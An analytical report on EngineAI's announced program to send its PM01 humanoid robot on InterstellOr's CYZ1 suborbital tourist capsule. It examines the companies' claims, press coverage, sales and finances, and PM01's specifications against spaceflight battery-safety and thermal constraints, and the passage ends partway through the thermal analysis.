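# EngineAI's plan to send its PM01 humanoid robot into space

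## The January 2026 announcement and the terms needed to follow it

The Humanoid Robot Astronaut Exploration Program is a joint project of two young Chinese companies: EngineAI, a humanoid robot maker in Shenzhen, and InterstellOr, a Beijing startup developing a spacecraft for paying passengers. They announced it in January 2026. The project centres on PM01, a robot with two arms and two legs that stands about 1.4 m tall and weighs about 42 kg. EngineAI released it in December 2024 for commercial and educational use, according to The Robot Report's *EngineAI releases PM01 humanoid robot for commercial, educational use* (2024).

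InterstellOr has put PM01 on its passenger list for short tourist trips to the edge of space, which it hopes to begin in 2028. The capsule for these trips, CYZ1, is still in development. In late November 2026, *太空旅游市场初具雏形 2028年亚轨道载人首飞* (吴, 2026) still gave "around 2028" as the date of the first crewed flight, and listed full-system flight tests, escape tests, life support and heat protection among the remaining work. EngineAI has also written about much larger jobs, such as maintaining the outside of space stations.

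### The sequence of announcements

On Sunday 18 January, InterstellOr said that a test version of CYZ1 had passed a trial of its landing system. The company hoisted a 5-tonne capsule a little over three metres and dropped it, according to Xinhua's *China's commercial crewed spacecraft test capsule completes land-buffering verification* (2026). Gas thrusters and an energy-absorbing base softened the impact. Ma and Peng, in *China startup Interstellor targets 2028 debut for commercial crewed flight*, noted that the company's claims about the trial had no independent verification. Wei (2026), in *SZ robot among China's 1st commercial space tourists*, ran a picture of CYZ1 touching down with a caption about a "test flight", although InterstellOr had announced only a drop from a hoist.

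Four days later, on Thursday 22 January, InterstellOr held a presentation in Chengdu, in southwest China, and showed a full-size test cabin. Wei reported that InterstellOr's press release that day included PM01 in the first group of tourists for 2028. The others on Wei's list are Li Licheng, an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering; Qiu Heng, chief marketing officer of AgiBot, another robot maker; Fu Zhekuan, a director of the investment firm QF Capital; Liu Baiqi, who heads the rocket firm Galactic Energy; and the actor Huang Jingyu. Most headlines were about Huang. The Standard's *Chinese actor Huang Jingyu becomes passenger 009 on suborbital spacecraft Crosser 1* mentions the robot further down, as "PM01 Xiao Qing".

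Passengers on this list may not fly on the first launch. CYZ1 has six seats, and Ma and Peng report reservations for more than 20 people, enough to fill more than three flights. Wei assigns PM01 and the five people named in the article to the inaugural flight, which would fill the cabin exactly. But Zhao (2026), who reported on the Chengdu event in *For some intrepid travelers, sky will not be limit*, wrote only of bookings on "the first few" flights. A seat costs 3 million yuan, about $430,000, and requires a 10% deposit to reserve. Zhao added that InterstellOr did not disclose whether every passenger had to pay, so EngineAI may have bought PM01's seat or received it free as publicity for both companies.

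EngineAI announced the joint program with Interstellor on 26 January 2026. Gasgoo's *Humanoid Robots Head to Space! ENGINEAI, Interstellor Form Strategic Partnership* reports that the two companies would adapt PM01 to space and try to move from ground trials to experiments in space. EngineAI (2026) listed station maintenance, inspection of hazardous areas and long-term stationing as work for robots, but did not specify a flight, spacecraft or launch date. The English version on its website is dated 10 April 2026, so readers could easily mistake it for a second agreement.

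The details about the seat, the spacecraft and the year come from InterstellOr, and those about repair work come from EngineAI. In their statements, neither company describes a flight on which PM01 would repair anything.

### The two companies

Zhao Tongyang founded EngineAI in October 2023. He had earlier started Dogotix, another Shenzhen robotics firm, and then led the humanoid robot program at the electric-car maker XPeng, according to Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *EngineAI taking orders for 'worker robot'*. EngineAI designs and builds its robots and the software that moves them. According to a company statement that AAP carried in May 2026, its range runs from the entry-level SA01, through the full-size SE01 and the smaller PM01, to the T800, which the company intends for heavy work. All are for use on the ground. One customer, Duolun Technology, has used the PM01 and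 the T800 to develop applications for directing traffic and teaching road safety, according to Tao's (2026) report from EngineAI's November developer conference, *Chinese humanoid robot maker, funds pledge at least 1b yuan*. EngineAI has also filed confidentially for a stock market listing in Hong Kong, according to Dina (2026) in *Humanoid robot maker EngineAI files for a Hong Kong IPO*.

Lei Shiqing founded InterstellOr in January 2023 and is its chief executive. She studied journalism, became a reporter and host at China Central Television, and took an interest in crewed spaceflight during a master's degree in applied psychology, according to China in Space's *Test Tourism Space Capsule Begins Assembly*. The same profile lists two rounds of investment. The larger, in December 2024, raised 30 million yuan (about $4.2 million), the price of ten tickets. All of it came from QF Capital, whose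 director Fu Zhekuan is now on the passenger list. InterstellOr is building the capsule and will rely on another company for the rocket.

People outside InterstellOr disagree about how much spaceflight experience it has. Zhu (2026), in *'Even the Most Outlandish Fantasies' Become Possible*, cited Craig Curran, an American travel agent who sells Virgin Galactic flights. Curran objected that InterstellOr's principals come from broadcasting, business administration and applied psychology, and have no aerospace credentials. This describes Lei fairly but leaves out the engineers. Zhao reported that CYZ1's chief designer, Zhang Minjie, came from the state-run China Academy of Space Technology, where he worked on the country's new crewed spaceship. KrASIA's *Interstellor is pioneering the future of space tourism with reusable spacecraft* credits the core technical team with work on China's state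 crewed flights, from Shenzhou 5 to Shenzhou 16. However, those engineers gained their experience in a national program with far more money and many more people than InterstellOr has.

### One partner under many names

InterstellOr's Chinese name is 穿越者 (Chuanyuezhe), which means roughly "one who crosses over". The company uses both names together in its account on the social network Weibo, "@interstellOr穿越者", which Sixth Tone's *China Startup Starts Selling Spaceflights at $430,000 a Seat* (2026) credits for a photograph. Translators who did not know the English name made up their own, so the company appears under several names that look like different firms.

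EngineAI's English text uses the name "Transcenders". China in Space translates the registered company name as "Beijing Traveler Manned Space Technology" and calls the capsule "Transcender-1", while The Standard calls the same capsule "Crosser 1". *China to send world's first humanoid robot into space* (Ngo, 2026) uses "Beijing Interstellar Human Spaceflight Technology", which differs by one letter from the company's own spelling. Dao Insights' *China reveals reusable crewed spacecraft ready for space tourism by 2028* gives a second Chinese company name, which begins with Chengdu instead of Beijing, but describes the same capsule and launch event.

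EngineAI's name causes the same problem on a smaller scale, because the company is called Zhongqing in Chinese. On 1 February Internet Info Agency (2026) reported a collaboration between "Zhongqing Robotics" and "Chuanyuezhe", without giving either English name. The oddest version is a news flash of 26 January, GMT8 Press' *Multiple robotic arms and the Voyager team have reached a deep strategic* (2026), in which the partners are "Robosen Robotics" and "Voyager". It otherwise follows EngineAI's announcement almost line by line.

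These reports all concern one agreement between two companies. The robot's model number, PM01, is the most reliable way to recognise the agreement, since every translator left it unchanged. The most reliable identifier for the spacecraft is the code CYZ1, from the initials of Chuan Yue Zhe.

### Suborbital flight, microgravity and other terms

A suborbital flight rises into space and falls back because the craft never gains enough sideways speed to circle the Earth. An orbital flight needs that speed, which is about 7.8 km per second in a low orbit. Lifting one kilogram to an altitude of 100 km takes about 1 megajoule, while giving it orbital speed takes about 30 megajoules (half the square of 7,800 metres per second).

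That difference explains much of the gap in price. Sixth Tone compared InterstellOr's $430,000 price with roughly $50 million for "comparable trips" with Elon Musk's SpaceX, but SpaceX takes its private passengers into orbit for days at a time. A seat on CYZ1 also cannot take PM01 to a space station, because a suborbital capsule that reached a station's altitude would still be moving several kilometres per second too slowly to dock. InterstellOr does plan an orbital craft, CYZ2. According to a company release reproduced in Pearlman (2026), *interstellOr suborbital spaceflights in China*, CYZ2 would be able to dock with other vehicles. Zhao reported that Lei expects its first crewed flight around 2032.

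The Kármán line, 100 km above sea level, is the commonly accepted edge of space. Jones (2026), in *Chinese space tourism startup eyes 2028 for 1st crewed mission*, calls it "an arbitrary boundary". The air thins gradually, with no abrupt change at that altitude. A passenger who crosses the line has been to space by this definition, whether or not the craft went into orbit.

Microgravity is the near-weightlessness that people and objects experience inside a vehicle in free fall. At 100 km, the Earth's pull is still about 97% as strong as at sea level, but the capsule and everything in it fall together, so nothing presses against the floor. InterstellOr promises passengers three to six minutes of microgravity in its release. On a space station, it lasts for the whole stay.

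Engineers divide work in space into intravehicular work, inside the pressurised cabin, and extravehicular work, outside it. Inside, a robot has air, a moderate temperature and people nearby who can switch it off. Outside, it has to cope with vacuum, radiation and large temperature swings, and it drifts away if it loses its grip and has no tether. PM01 would stay inside as a passenger on CYZ1, but the station maintenance in EngineAI's announcement is extravehicular.

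Embodied AI senses and acts through a physical body, such as a robot. Its software has to suit both the body and the surroundings. For example, a robot that learns to balance on a floor learns with its weight pressing its feet down. EngineAI calls PM01 an "embodied general intelligence agent", a product label that does not specify which tasks the robot can do without help.

### Whether PM01 will fly, and whether it could work in space

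The plan raises two separate questions, whether PM01 will fly and whether it could do useful work in space. The robot could make the trip strapped into a seat with its power off, or it could be capable of useful work but never get a flight.

Whether PM01 flies depends mostly on CYZ1, a spacecraft that EngineAI does not build. The best evidence is CYZ1's test record, followed by the two companies' statements, judged against what each has delivered so far. The robot's design matters less, but it still matters because someone will have to approve a 42 kg battery-powered machine for a small cabin with people in it.

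The companies' statements are much weaker evidence about useful work, since they contain plans and no results from space. Calculations from PM01's published design can show where vacuum, heat and weightlessness would cause it trouble. Laboratory and simulation tests of similar machines show whether engineers know how to control a robot with limbs when it has no floor to stand on. Several robots, some of them humanoid, have already been to space. Their record is the closest thing to direct evidence of what a machine like PM01 could do there, although they differed from it in design and most were supported by a space agency's engineers.

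## The companies' claims and their record

EngineAI's announcement is the fullest account of the program that either company has published. Its English version appeared about ten weeks after the January original and reports no work done in between.

### The text of the announcement

EngineAI calls PM01 the "core platform" of the program, able to "perceive, think, and act". It says the robot has precise sensing, motion control that reacts within milliseconds, and software that makes decisions by itself. EngineAI does not describe a special version for space, so these appear to be features of the model it already sells for use on the ground.

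The two companies would share the work of adapting PM01. EngineAI would contribute its experience with motion control and embodied AI, while InterstellOr would contribute space engineering, knowledge of the space environment and, according to EngineAI, skill in "the execution of space exploration missions". That last claim is generous, because InterstellOr has not yet flown a spacecraft, although some of its engineers worked on China's state missions.

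EngineAI also writes that the partnership grew out of "scenario simulations, and comprehensive risk assessments", but does not specify what the simulations covered. The phrase could mean a simulation of PM01 moving its arms in free fall, which would be useful evidence, or a planning exercise about possible uses for a robot, which would be much less useful. Gasgoo reports several rounds of joint simulation and several rounds of "rigorous ground testing" but gives no results. The report of ground testing adds little evidence, since a company would test any robot on the ground before selling it.

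EngineAI discusses maintenance, inspection and long stays in space in terms of robots in general, and later mentions lunar bases and the use of resources in space. For PM01 itself, it promises only that the partners will keep improving the robot's "adaptability to space environments" and its ability to carry out missions. Their goal is to make it "the world's first humanoid robot astronaut".

NASA's humanoid Robonaut 2 reached the International Space Station in 2011, so EngineAI's goal depends on what "astronaut" means, which the company does not explain. EngineAI also makes a safer claim, that PM01 is the first Chinese humanoid with embodied AI to set "its sights" on space. Because this claim is about ambition, announcing a plan is enough to meet it.

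EngineAI leaves out most of what an outsider would need to follow the project:

- a first task for PM01
- results from any test
- a budget
- milestones with dates
- a named flight or spacecraft

The most important omission from EngineAI's plan is a specific task. If the company had chosen one, such as loosening a particular bolt or photographing a damaged panel, engineers could work out how much force the hands need, how long the battery must last and how the robot would hold on, then compare those requirements with PM01's specifications. "Extravehicular station maintenance" is too broad for this because it covers everything from wiping a window to replacing a pump.

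### The case for robot astronauts

The general idea has support well beyond the two companies. An astronaut outside a station depends on a suit for air, pressure and cooling, and a serious fault in any of them can be fatal. A robot needs no air, food or sleep, and if it fails, the crew loses only a machine. It could also monitor equipment for months, or enter an area where mission controllers would not want to send a person.

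A human shape makes sense for such a robot because space stations have handrails, hatches, tools and switches made for human bodies. A robot with two arms and suitable hands could use them as they are. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Review of Humanoid Robotic Astronauts for Space Missions*, give this compatibility as the main attraction of humanoids. They expect robots to do more inspection, maintenance, logistics and crew assistance as missions become longer and more autonomous. NASA also has plans for humanoids, according to Paul (2026) in *NASA wants to send humanoid robots to the moon*.

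PM01 would add a low price of 88,000 yuan (about $12,600), according to 张 (2026), in *一脚踹翻CEO的众擎机器人，野心藏不住了*, a profile of EngineAI on the Chinese business site DoNews. At that price, a space station could keep spares and engineers could test several robots until they broke, neither of which is possible for a space agency that has built a single expensive robot. This may be the best argument for using a mass-produced robot, but EngineAI does not make it in its announcement.

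EngineAI argues that space would serve as a testing ground, and that methods that work in such harsh conditions would make robots on Earth more reliable, adaptable and independent. This is partly convincing, because a robot that can detect its own faults and recover without help would be valuable in a factory as well as on a space station.

However, many of the problems that hold humanoids back on Earth differ from those in space. 张 writes that humanoids lose their way, stall or abandon tasks when they meet uneven floors, dust and oil, sudden changes of light, or random obstacles. Of these, only the changes of light are typical of work in orbit. Fang and colleagues list difficulties that ground robots do not face, including a free-floating body and intermittent contact with surfaces. Progress on these would do little to help a robot in a shopping centre, and EngineAI gives no example of a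 space result that its customers could use.

### The jobs and the seat

The only flight on offer differs greatly from the work described in the announcement. CGTN (2026) quoted Yang Yuguang, chair of the Space Transportation Committee of the International Astronautical Federation, on the difference in speed: a suborbital craft has to reach only about 1 km per second. According to Zhao, the whole trip on CYZ1 would last 20 minutes.

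| | Work in EngineAI's announcement | Seat on CYZ1 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Outside a space station | Inside the pressurised cabin |
| Speed | About 7.8 km per second, to stay in orbit | About 1 km per second |
| Duration | Long stays | 20 minutes, with three to six minutes of microgravity |
| Main conditions | Vacuum, microgravity, temperature swings, radiation | Microgravity, and the forces of launch and landing |

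EngineAI names four hazards of space, but PM01 would experience only microgravity to any great extent, because it would be inside the cabin and the flight is too short for radiation to build up.

A few minutes of microgravity could still be useful. If PM01 floated free and moved one arm, engineers could measure how far the rest of its body turned and compare the result with their simulations. But InterstellOr has announced the robot as a passenger, and neither company has said whether PM01 would be switched on during the flight or allowed to leave its seat with people in the cabin.

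### PM01's place on the passenger list

InterstellOr has promised PM01 a place in its first group of tourists, but that group is too large for one launch. The Standard identifies nine passengers, including "PM01 Xiao Qing", and Wei adds a tenth, the investor Fu Zhekuan. CGTN, citing InterstellOr's website, says the capsule carries at most seven passengers, so at least three of the ten will have to wait for a later flight.

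The passenger numbers do not establish who will fly first. Qiu Heng of AgiBot is passenger 001 and the actor Huang Jingyu is passenger 009. If people boarded in numerical order, Huang would be on the second flight, but Wei lists him for the first. The numbers may instead record the order in which people signed up. *Space.com*'s report, *Chinese space tourism startup eyes 2028 for 1st crewed mission*, puts Huang on "an early flight", which is consistent with both explanations. The evidence therefore supports a place for PM01 on one of the first few flights, but not a firm promise of the first.

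It is also unclear how firm the robot's booking is. In a China Daily item carried by NetEase, InterstellOr claimed that it had more than 20 reservations but had signed contracts with only "more than a dozen" paying tourists. According to the item, Qiu signed in November 2023 and paid for the ticket personally. The Standard counts PM01 among the "paid space tourists", but InterstellOr did not disclose whether everyone had to pay, so that description may not apply to the robot.

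### How press reports changed the story

Many reporters worked from EngineAI's announcement or from one another, and some made the plan sound more definite or more ambitious than the announcement did. Edwards (2026) wrote in *China unveils plans to send a humanoid into space* that EngineAI "says it wants to send its PM01 humanoid robot into orbit". EngineAI's English text does not use the word "orbit", and CYZ1 cannot reach orbit. The idea may have come from coverage like Gasgoo's, which mentioned algorithms for "on-orbit tasks".

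Ngo summarized the partnership accurately, but the headline about sending the "world's first humanoid robot into space" is wrong, because other humanoids have already been there. EngineAI had claimed less. It wrote of a first humanoid "astronaut", and only as a goal.

Internet Info Agency misreported the program's purpose, writing that it "aims to validate" PM01's ability to inspect and maintain equipment outside a spacecraft. EngineAI had described such work as something robots could do in future, and had announced no trial of it. A reader of the agency's report would reasonably expect a test outside a spacecraft, but InterstellOr has announced a place for PM01 only inside one.

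Having several articles adds little to the evidence. Ngo credits the website Interesting Engineering for the list of possible jobs, and Xalq Qazeti's *World’s first robot astronaut* credits the same website for its whole story. Edwards's and Ngo's articles don't mention the tourist seat, while Wei's covers the seat but omits the repair work. Someone who read only one of these three would be unlikely to notice how different the seat and the repair work are.

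### Sales, orders and finances

Outsiders can check some of EngineAI's statements, though not its simulations. EngineAI shipped about 400 robots in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia that 张 takes from the share prospectus of Unitree, a rival in Hangzhou. AgiBot shipped 5,168, and Unitree shipped more than 5,500 after an adjustment.

Earlier estimates differ for Unitree but hardly at all for EngineAI. In January, Omdia estimated that Unitree had shipped 4,200 robots and EngineAI between 150 and 500, according to China Daily's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported that Omdia estimated EngineAI's share at 3% of about 13,000 robots, or roughly 390. EngineAI's account of its past sales agrees with these figures. Its founder, Zhao Tongyang, spoke of "hundreds of PM01 units in 2025" in the company statement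 that AAP carried.

EngineAI told 张 that it puts working technology first, prefers steady growth, and was concentrating on a core group of customers and improving its robots in real settings before expanding. This is sensible for a young robot company, but it fits poorly with EngineAI's production targets. In January 2026 Zhao Tongyang said that EngineAI had prepared capacity for 4,000 to 5,000 robots, and that the ideal target for 2027 and 2028 was 30,000 to 50,000.

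By May the company was claiming "10,000-unit" capacity at a new factory in Shenzhen, where it said a robot could leave the line every 15 minutes. The arithmetic is plausible, since making 10,000 robots at that rate would take 2,500 hours, or a little over 300 eight-hour days. But 10,000 is 25 times the number of robots EngineAI shipped in 2025, and the factory's capacity does not show that the company can sell that many.

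By January 2026, EngineAI had more than 500 million yuan in annual framework orders for patrols and inspection, guiding visitors and shoppers, and manufacturing. A framework order sets out what a customer expects to buy, usually in batches and under conditions, and 张 warns that nobody knows how much of this will become revenue. At list prices, 500 million yuan would buy about 5,700 PM01s or 2,800 of the larger T800s. If the 400 robots EngineAI shipped in 2025 had all been PM01s sold at 88,000 yuan each, they would have brought in about 35 million yuan.

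Investors have nevertheless been willing to pay for growth. In May 2025 EngineAI hoped to raise 1 billion yuan ($139 million) at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *EngineAI Targets $1 Billion Valuation as Chinese Robots Heat Up* (2025). In April 2026 it closed a $200 million round that valued it at more than 10 billion yuan, or about $1.5 billion. The Henan Investment Group's Huirong Fund and the electronics manufacturer Luxshare Precision led the round. Gasgoo's report on the round also lists Duolun Technology as an investor. Duolun is also the customer that uses EngineAI's robots for traffic and road safety, so its interest in the robots is partly financial.

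Reports of the confidential Hong Kong filing followed in June. The size and timing of the share sale were still undecided, according to The Standard's *Chinas EngineAI and Dreame Technology eye Hong Kong IPOs Bloomberg reports*. Dina said of the sector that "the supply is real; the demand is not proven". If the listing goes ahead, EngineAI will have to publish a prospectus with its revenue and main risks. The prospectus could also show whether the company spends a significant amount on the space program.

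### The front flip and the T800 videos

EngineAI owes much of its fame to videos. According to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission, PM01 went viral with a dance based on the film *Kung Fu Hustle* and an encounter with the streamer IShowSpeed. The robot's best-known feat is a front flip, which EngineAI claimed in 2025 was the first by a humanoid robot. *Xalq Qazeti* repeats that claim in its story about the space program.

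A front flip requires strong motors and fast control, so it is evidence of engineering skill. PM01 is also in free fall while it is in the air, probably the closest EngineAI has shown it coming to microgravity. But this lasts less than a second, and PM01 gets its height and most of its spin by pushing against the floor. A robot floating in a cabin has nothing to push against unless it first takes hold of something.

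The T800 caused more argument. On 3 December 2025, EngineAI released a video of the robot breaking doors, throwing punches and performing jumping kicks. Thao (2025), in *Chinese humanoid robot’s martial-arts demo sparks skepticism*, reported that some viewers suspected computer graphics, even though EngineAI stated in the video that it contained none and ran at normal speed. The company published behind-the-scenes footage the next day. The Express Tribune's *Chinese firm shares video to counter claims* (2025) reported that EngineAI was also pursuing entertainment, with a robot boxing event planned for later that month.

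EngineAI then posted a video of a T800 kicking Zhao Tongyang to the ground. BGR's *Humanoid Robot Showed Off Its Fighting Abilities By Kicking The Company's CEO* describes it as another answer to rumours that the company had not used a real robot. 张 reports that posts on the subject drew more than 120 million views in 24 hours, as well as complaints that EngineAI had staged or edited the scene as marketing. At the 2026 World Robot Conference, Zhao Tongyang replied that the robot really had become that capable and that he had wanted to see how strong it was.

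The behind-the-scenes footage is reasonable evidence that the T800 exists and can make these movements, although it came from the company under suspicion. It is weaker evidence against staging, because a real robot can deliver the kick in a rehearsed scene, with an operator choosing the moment. In his reply, as 张 quotes it, Zhao Tongyang discussed the strength of the kick but did not explain how much the robot decided for itself.

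EngineAI advertises PM01's "autonomous decision-making", but a rehearsed kick or flip does not test the abilities a robot would need to repair a station. It would have to find the right part, judge whether its grip was secure and stop when something went wrong.

### News of the program since January 2026

A search of Chinese and English sources up to early December 2026 found no progress report on the astronaut program. The search included EngineAI's announcements, reports on its business and finances, and coverage of its November developer conference. Recent English news about humanoids in space was about other projects, such as the NASA plans that Paul described.

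The conference, held in Shenzhen on 25 November, would have been a natural place for an update, but neither ITBear's summary nor EngineAI's mentions space. ITBear's *众擎举办全球开发者大会 聚焦人形机器人商用与场景落地* (2026) gives the main topics as technical progress in embodied AI and its practical use. EngineAI's own summary, *独行快，众行远* (2026), leads with two foundation models for robots (general-purpose models that developers can adapt to different tasks) and a system for automated inspection.

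张's profile, published in October, doesn't mention the program either, although it discusses EngineAI's products, orders and plans at length. It mainly covers a scheme to give outside developers access to the company's software, models and data. EngineAI is also providing simulation files so developers can test programs before running them on a real robot. If the files include an accurate model of PM01, researchers could use them to simulate how the robot moves without gravity, without waiting for EngineAI to publish anything.

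The two companies may have done work they have not announced. But EngineAI held a conference, issued press releases and spoke to reporters during these months, so it had many chances to mention a successful test.

### Publicity or early engineering

The prices are one reason to suspect that the program is mainly publicity. A seat on CYZ1 costs 3 million yuan, as much as 34 PM01s, and the 10% deposit alone would buy three. Engineers could put one in a vacuum chamber, heat and cool another, and expose the third to radiation. Renting the test facilities would cost extra, but the engineers would learn far more about work outside a station than they would from a few minutes in a cabin. A company mainly interested in repair work would probably run such tests before reserving a seat.

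Both companies also gain from the attention. InterstellOr can add a robot to a passenger list that already includes an actor and a poet. EngineAI can present PM01 as a future astronaut while competing with much larger rivals. The marketing chief of one of those rivals, AgiBot, is already on the list as passenger 001. EngineAI labels its English page about the program "Media Coverage".

The timing is weaker evidence. EngineAI announced the program in January, closed its funding round in April and reportedly filed for a listing by June. But 张 counts eight funding rounds in less than three years, so almost any announcement would have come shortly before or after one.

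The plan can also reasonably be read as early engineering. Companies often announce a partnership before they have results, and the announcement describes adapting PM01 as future work. A short flight would be a sensible first step because it is much cheaper than a trip to orbit and could provide data on vibration, launch forces and movement in microgravity. EngineAI can also afford it, since the full price of a seat is about 0.2% of what the company raised in April.

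This defence has weakened since January. After more than ten months, an active engineering program would probably have something modest to show, such as a modified joint, a named project leader or a photograph of PM01 in a test chamber. Zhao reported that InterstellOr plans two uncrewed test flights before it carries passengers. These would suit an experimental robot better than a tourist flight, because nobody would be aboard if its battery caught fire or an arm struck something. Neither company has announced that PM01 will fly on either test flight.

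On present evidence, publicity is the better explanation for the plan. A publicity motive does not make PM01 less likely to fly, because InterstellOr could keep its promise by carrying the robot switched off.

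## PM01's design measured against the conditions of spaceflight

PM01's published specifications and basic physics give a rough idea of how the robot on sale today would perform in a cabin seat and outside a space station.

### The published specifications

EngineAI sells PM01 in business and education editions, which differ mainly in sensors and computing. Both are 1.4 m tall, with an arm span of 1.44 m. For both, EngineAI lists a top speed of more than 2 m per second and a 10 amp-hour battery that lasts nearly two hours.

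| | Business edition | Education edition |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with battery | About 42 kg | Nearly 43 kg |
| Degrees of freedom | 23 | 24 |
| Depth cameras | None listed | Two, in the head and waist |
| Basic computer | 4-core processor | 4-core processor |
| Additional computer | None listed | NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX, 16 GB |
| Development by the owner | Not listed | Supported |

The companies have not announced which edition would fly. A robot without a depth camera, which measures the distance to objects, would have great difficulty finding a handrail by itself, so EngineAI's claims about PM01's perception fit the education edition much better. That edition is also closer to the robot EngineAI launched in 2024, which had Intel and NVIDIA processors and a depth camera, according to Maginative's *EngineAI Expands Lineup with PM01*.

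PM01 has 23 degrees of freedom, with five in each arm, six in each leg and one in the waist. The education edition has one more, probably in the head. Robotic Gizmos' *ENGINEAI PM01 Intel N97 + NVIDIA Jetson Orin Humanoid Robot* lists the arm joints as two in the shoulder and one each in the upper arm, elbow and forearm. To hold a tool at any position and angle within reach, an arm needs at least six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for angle. On the ground, PM01 can make up for the missing one by turning its waist or taking a step. A floating robot cannot step, and turning its waist would swing its legs the other way.

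The motors are strong for such a light robot. EngineAI lists two types, with maximum torques (turning forces) of 145 and 50 newton-metres. If the stronger motor drives the knee, it could just about support the robot's whole weight at the end of the lower leg. EngineAI claimed 300 newton-metres in its launch material, and some resellers still repeat that figure. Even 145 newton-metres is ample for space, where the legs have no weight to carry.

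PM01's greatest shortcoming for repair work is that it has no hands, so it cannot grip a handrail or turn a spanner. EngineAI's specifications do not include any, and Maverick Drone's *EngineAI PM01 EDU Bipedal Robot* lists the contents of the education edition as the robot, one battery and a charger. EngineAI has a suitable hand with seven degrees of freedom, touch sensors and a payload of 5 kg, but lists it only for the Pro and Max editions of the larger T800. A laboratory could probably fit a hand to PM01, since EngineAI supports further development of the education edition.

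### The energy in the battery

EngineAI publishes the battery's charge but not its energy, which safety rules use. The charger supplies 54.6 V. A common lithium-ion cell is full at 4.2 V, so the pack almost certainly has 13 cells, or groups of cells, in series. With a typical average of 3.6 V per cell, the energy is:

13 × 3.6 V × 10 Ah ≈ 470 watt-hours (Wh)

If PM01's battery lasts two hours, the robot uses about 235 watts on average. For comparison, FFTAI (2025) lists a 475 Wh battery weighing up to 3.2 kg for its similar humanoid, which weighs 39 kg, is about 1.25 m tall and also runs for about two hours on a charge.

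EngineAI's *Product Safe Use Statement and Disclaimer*, which covers all the company's humanoids, seems to contradict this estimate because it lists a 71.4 V, 20 Ah battery. PM01's 54.6 V charger could not fully charge a 71.4 V battery, so these figures probably belong to the T800, which weighs twice as much as PM01.

### Thermal runaway and the rules for crewed spacecraft

The main danger of a lithium battery is thermal runaway. A short circuit, overcharging or outside heat warms a cell until its chemicals react with one another. These reactions release heat, which speeds them up, and within seconds the temperature rises out of control. The cell may then burst or release hot, flammable gas, and its heat can set off the cells beside it.

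The first lithium-ion battery on a human spaceflight powered a video camera aboard the space shuttle *Columbia*, according to Tech Briefs' *NASA battery safety exams influence commercial product testing*. PM01's battery is far larger than a camera's, and NASA's *Crewed Space Vehicle Battery Safety Requirements* (2017) sets much stricter rules for large batteries than for small ones.

NASA sorts batteries into three risk classes. The lowest covers batteries of less than 4 Wh. The middle class covers ordinary commercial lithium-ion batteries of less than 20 V and 60 Wh, which must stay safe after one protection fails. Anything larger belongs in the highest class, "catastrophic", and must stay safe, or shut down safely, after any two independent protections fail. PM01's battery falls in this class, with nearly three times the voltage limit of the middle class and about eight times its energy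 limit.

Another rule applies to batteries that store more than 80 Wh and use cells that store more than 80 Wh per kilogram. Engineers have to work out what would happen if a cell in the worst possible place went into thermal runaway, and whether the runaway would spread to the other cells. FFTAI's battery stores about 150 Wh per kilogram, and PM01's is probably similar, so PM01's battery would need this evaluation.

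These thresholds still allow large batteries. NASA accepts any battery that engineers can make safe for its intended use, as long as they prove it with tests. They overcharge and short-circuit cells and measure the pressure at which the cells burst, then shake complete batteries harder than a launch would. NASA does not accept a manufacturer's specification sheet as proof of how a cell performs.

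Engineers have to repeat the qualification tests for each new production lot of a commercial battery. This weakens the case for a mass-produced space robot. If several PM01s had batteries from different lots, the tests could easily cost more than the robots.

InterstellOr does not have to follow NASA's rules, and NASA lists the document as active but not as one of its mandatory standards. The document is still a good guide to the hazard, which is the same in any small cabin. A presentation by NASA engineers at the Johnson Space Center describes a battery fire in space as a much bigger threat to the crew than an equivalent fire on Earth.

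EngineAI's fire instructions say that if a battery smokes or burns, people should leave at once and someone should use a dry powder or carbon dioxide extinguisher. If the battery is inside the robot, nobody should try to remove it. Passengers in a capsule cannot leave, and powder or carbon dioxide would contaminate the air they breathe. NASA treats even a leak without a fire as catastrophic if the electrolyte, the liquid inside the cells, reaches the second level of the agency's toxicity scale, as many common electrolytes do.

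If PM01 flies in a cabin seat, the simplest solution is to leave its battery on the ground, which would be easy because the battery has a quick release. If the companies wanted PM01 to move during the flight, they could fit a much smaller battery, since running at 235 watts for six minutes would use only about 24 Wh. But the motors would still need roughly 47 V, which would put even the small battery in NASA's highest risk class.

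Work outside the spacecraft would need a full-size battery that passes harder tests. A battery for use inside a cabin has to survive at least six hours at less than 1% of normal air pressure, in case the cabin leaks. One for use outside also goes through cycles of heat and cold in a near-perfect vacuum. EngineAI recommends storing its batteries at altitudes below 1,500 m, at close to normal air pressure, and forbids charging them below 0°C. According to NASA's document, charging in the cold can cause metallic lithium to build up inside the cell, which can later lead to a failure or a fire.

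### Losing heat in a vacuum

All the electrical energy PM01 uses becomes heat, apart from the little that goes into moving things. On the ground, the robot loses most of this heat to the air by convection. Air touching a warm motor heats up and rises, and cooler air takes its place. A fan speeds this up.

Outside a spacecraft there is no air, so convection stops and a fan is useless. Some heat can flow into a handrail or foothold by conduction, but nearly all of it has to leave as infrared radiation. The amount depends on temperature:

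P = εσAT⁴

Here P is the power in watts, A is the surface area and T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). The emissivity, ε, measures how well a surface radiates, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power.

EngineAI does not publish PM01's surface area or emissivity. Assume 1.5 square metres and an emissivity of 0.9, which is typical of paint and plastic. Assume also that the whole robot is at one temperature, in shadow, with only cold space around it. It then loses 235 watts when its temperature is about 235 K, or −38°C. (The matching numbers are a coincidence.)

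In sunlight, if the robot exposes half a square metre to the Sun and absorbs half the light that hits it, it takes in another 340 watts and settles at about 21°C. A dark surface that absorbed 90% of the light would raise this to about 51°C. Engineers can manage the average temperature with coatings that reflect more sunlight and heaters for when the robot is in shadow.

PM01 would probably also use less power when it floats, because its motors would not have to hold up its body. If it used 100 watts instead of 235, its temperature in shadow would settle at −83°C. Heat from the Earth would keep it warmer than this in a low orbit, but a robot waiting for its next job might still need heaters, which would drain the battery.

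### Hot spots in joints and computers

Heat is a greater problem where the robot produces it in a small space, and parts there could overheat while the outer panels are freezing. A motor that gives off 30 watts during hard work, and can radiate only from its own 300-square-centimetre casing, would settle at about 101°C even in shadow. A computer that gives off 20 watts through a 100-square-centimetre cooling plate would reach about 172°C. Many processors slow down or switch off at around 100°C.

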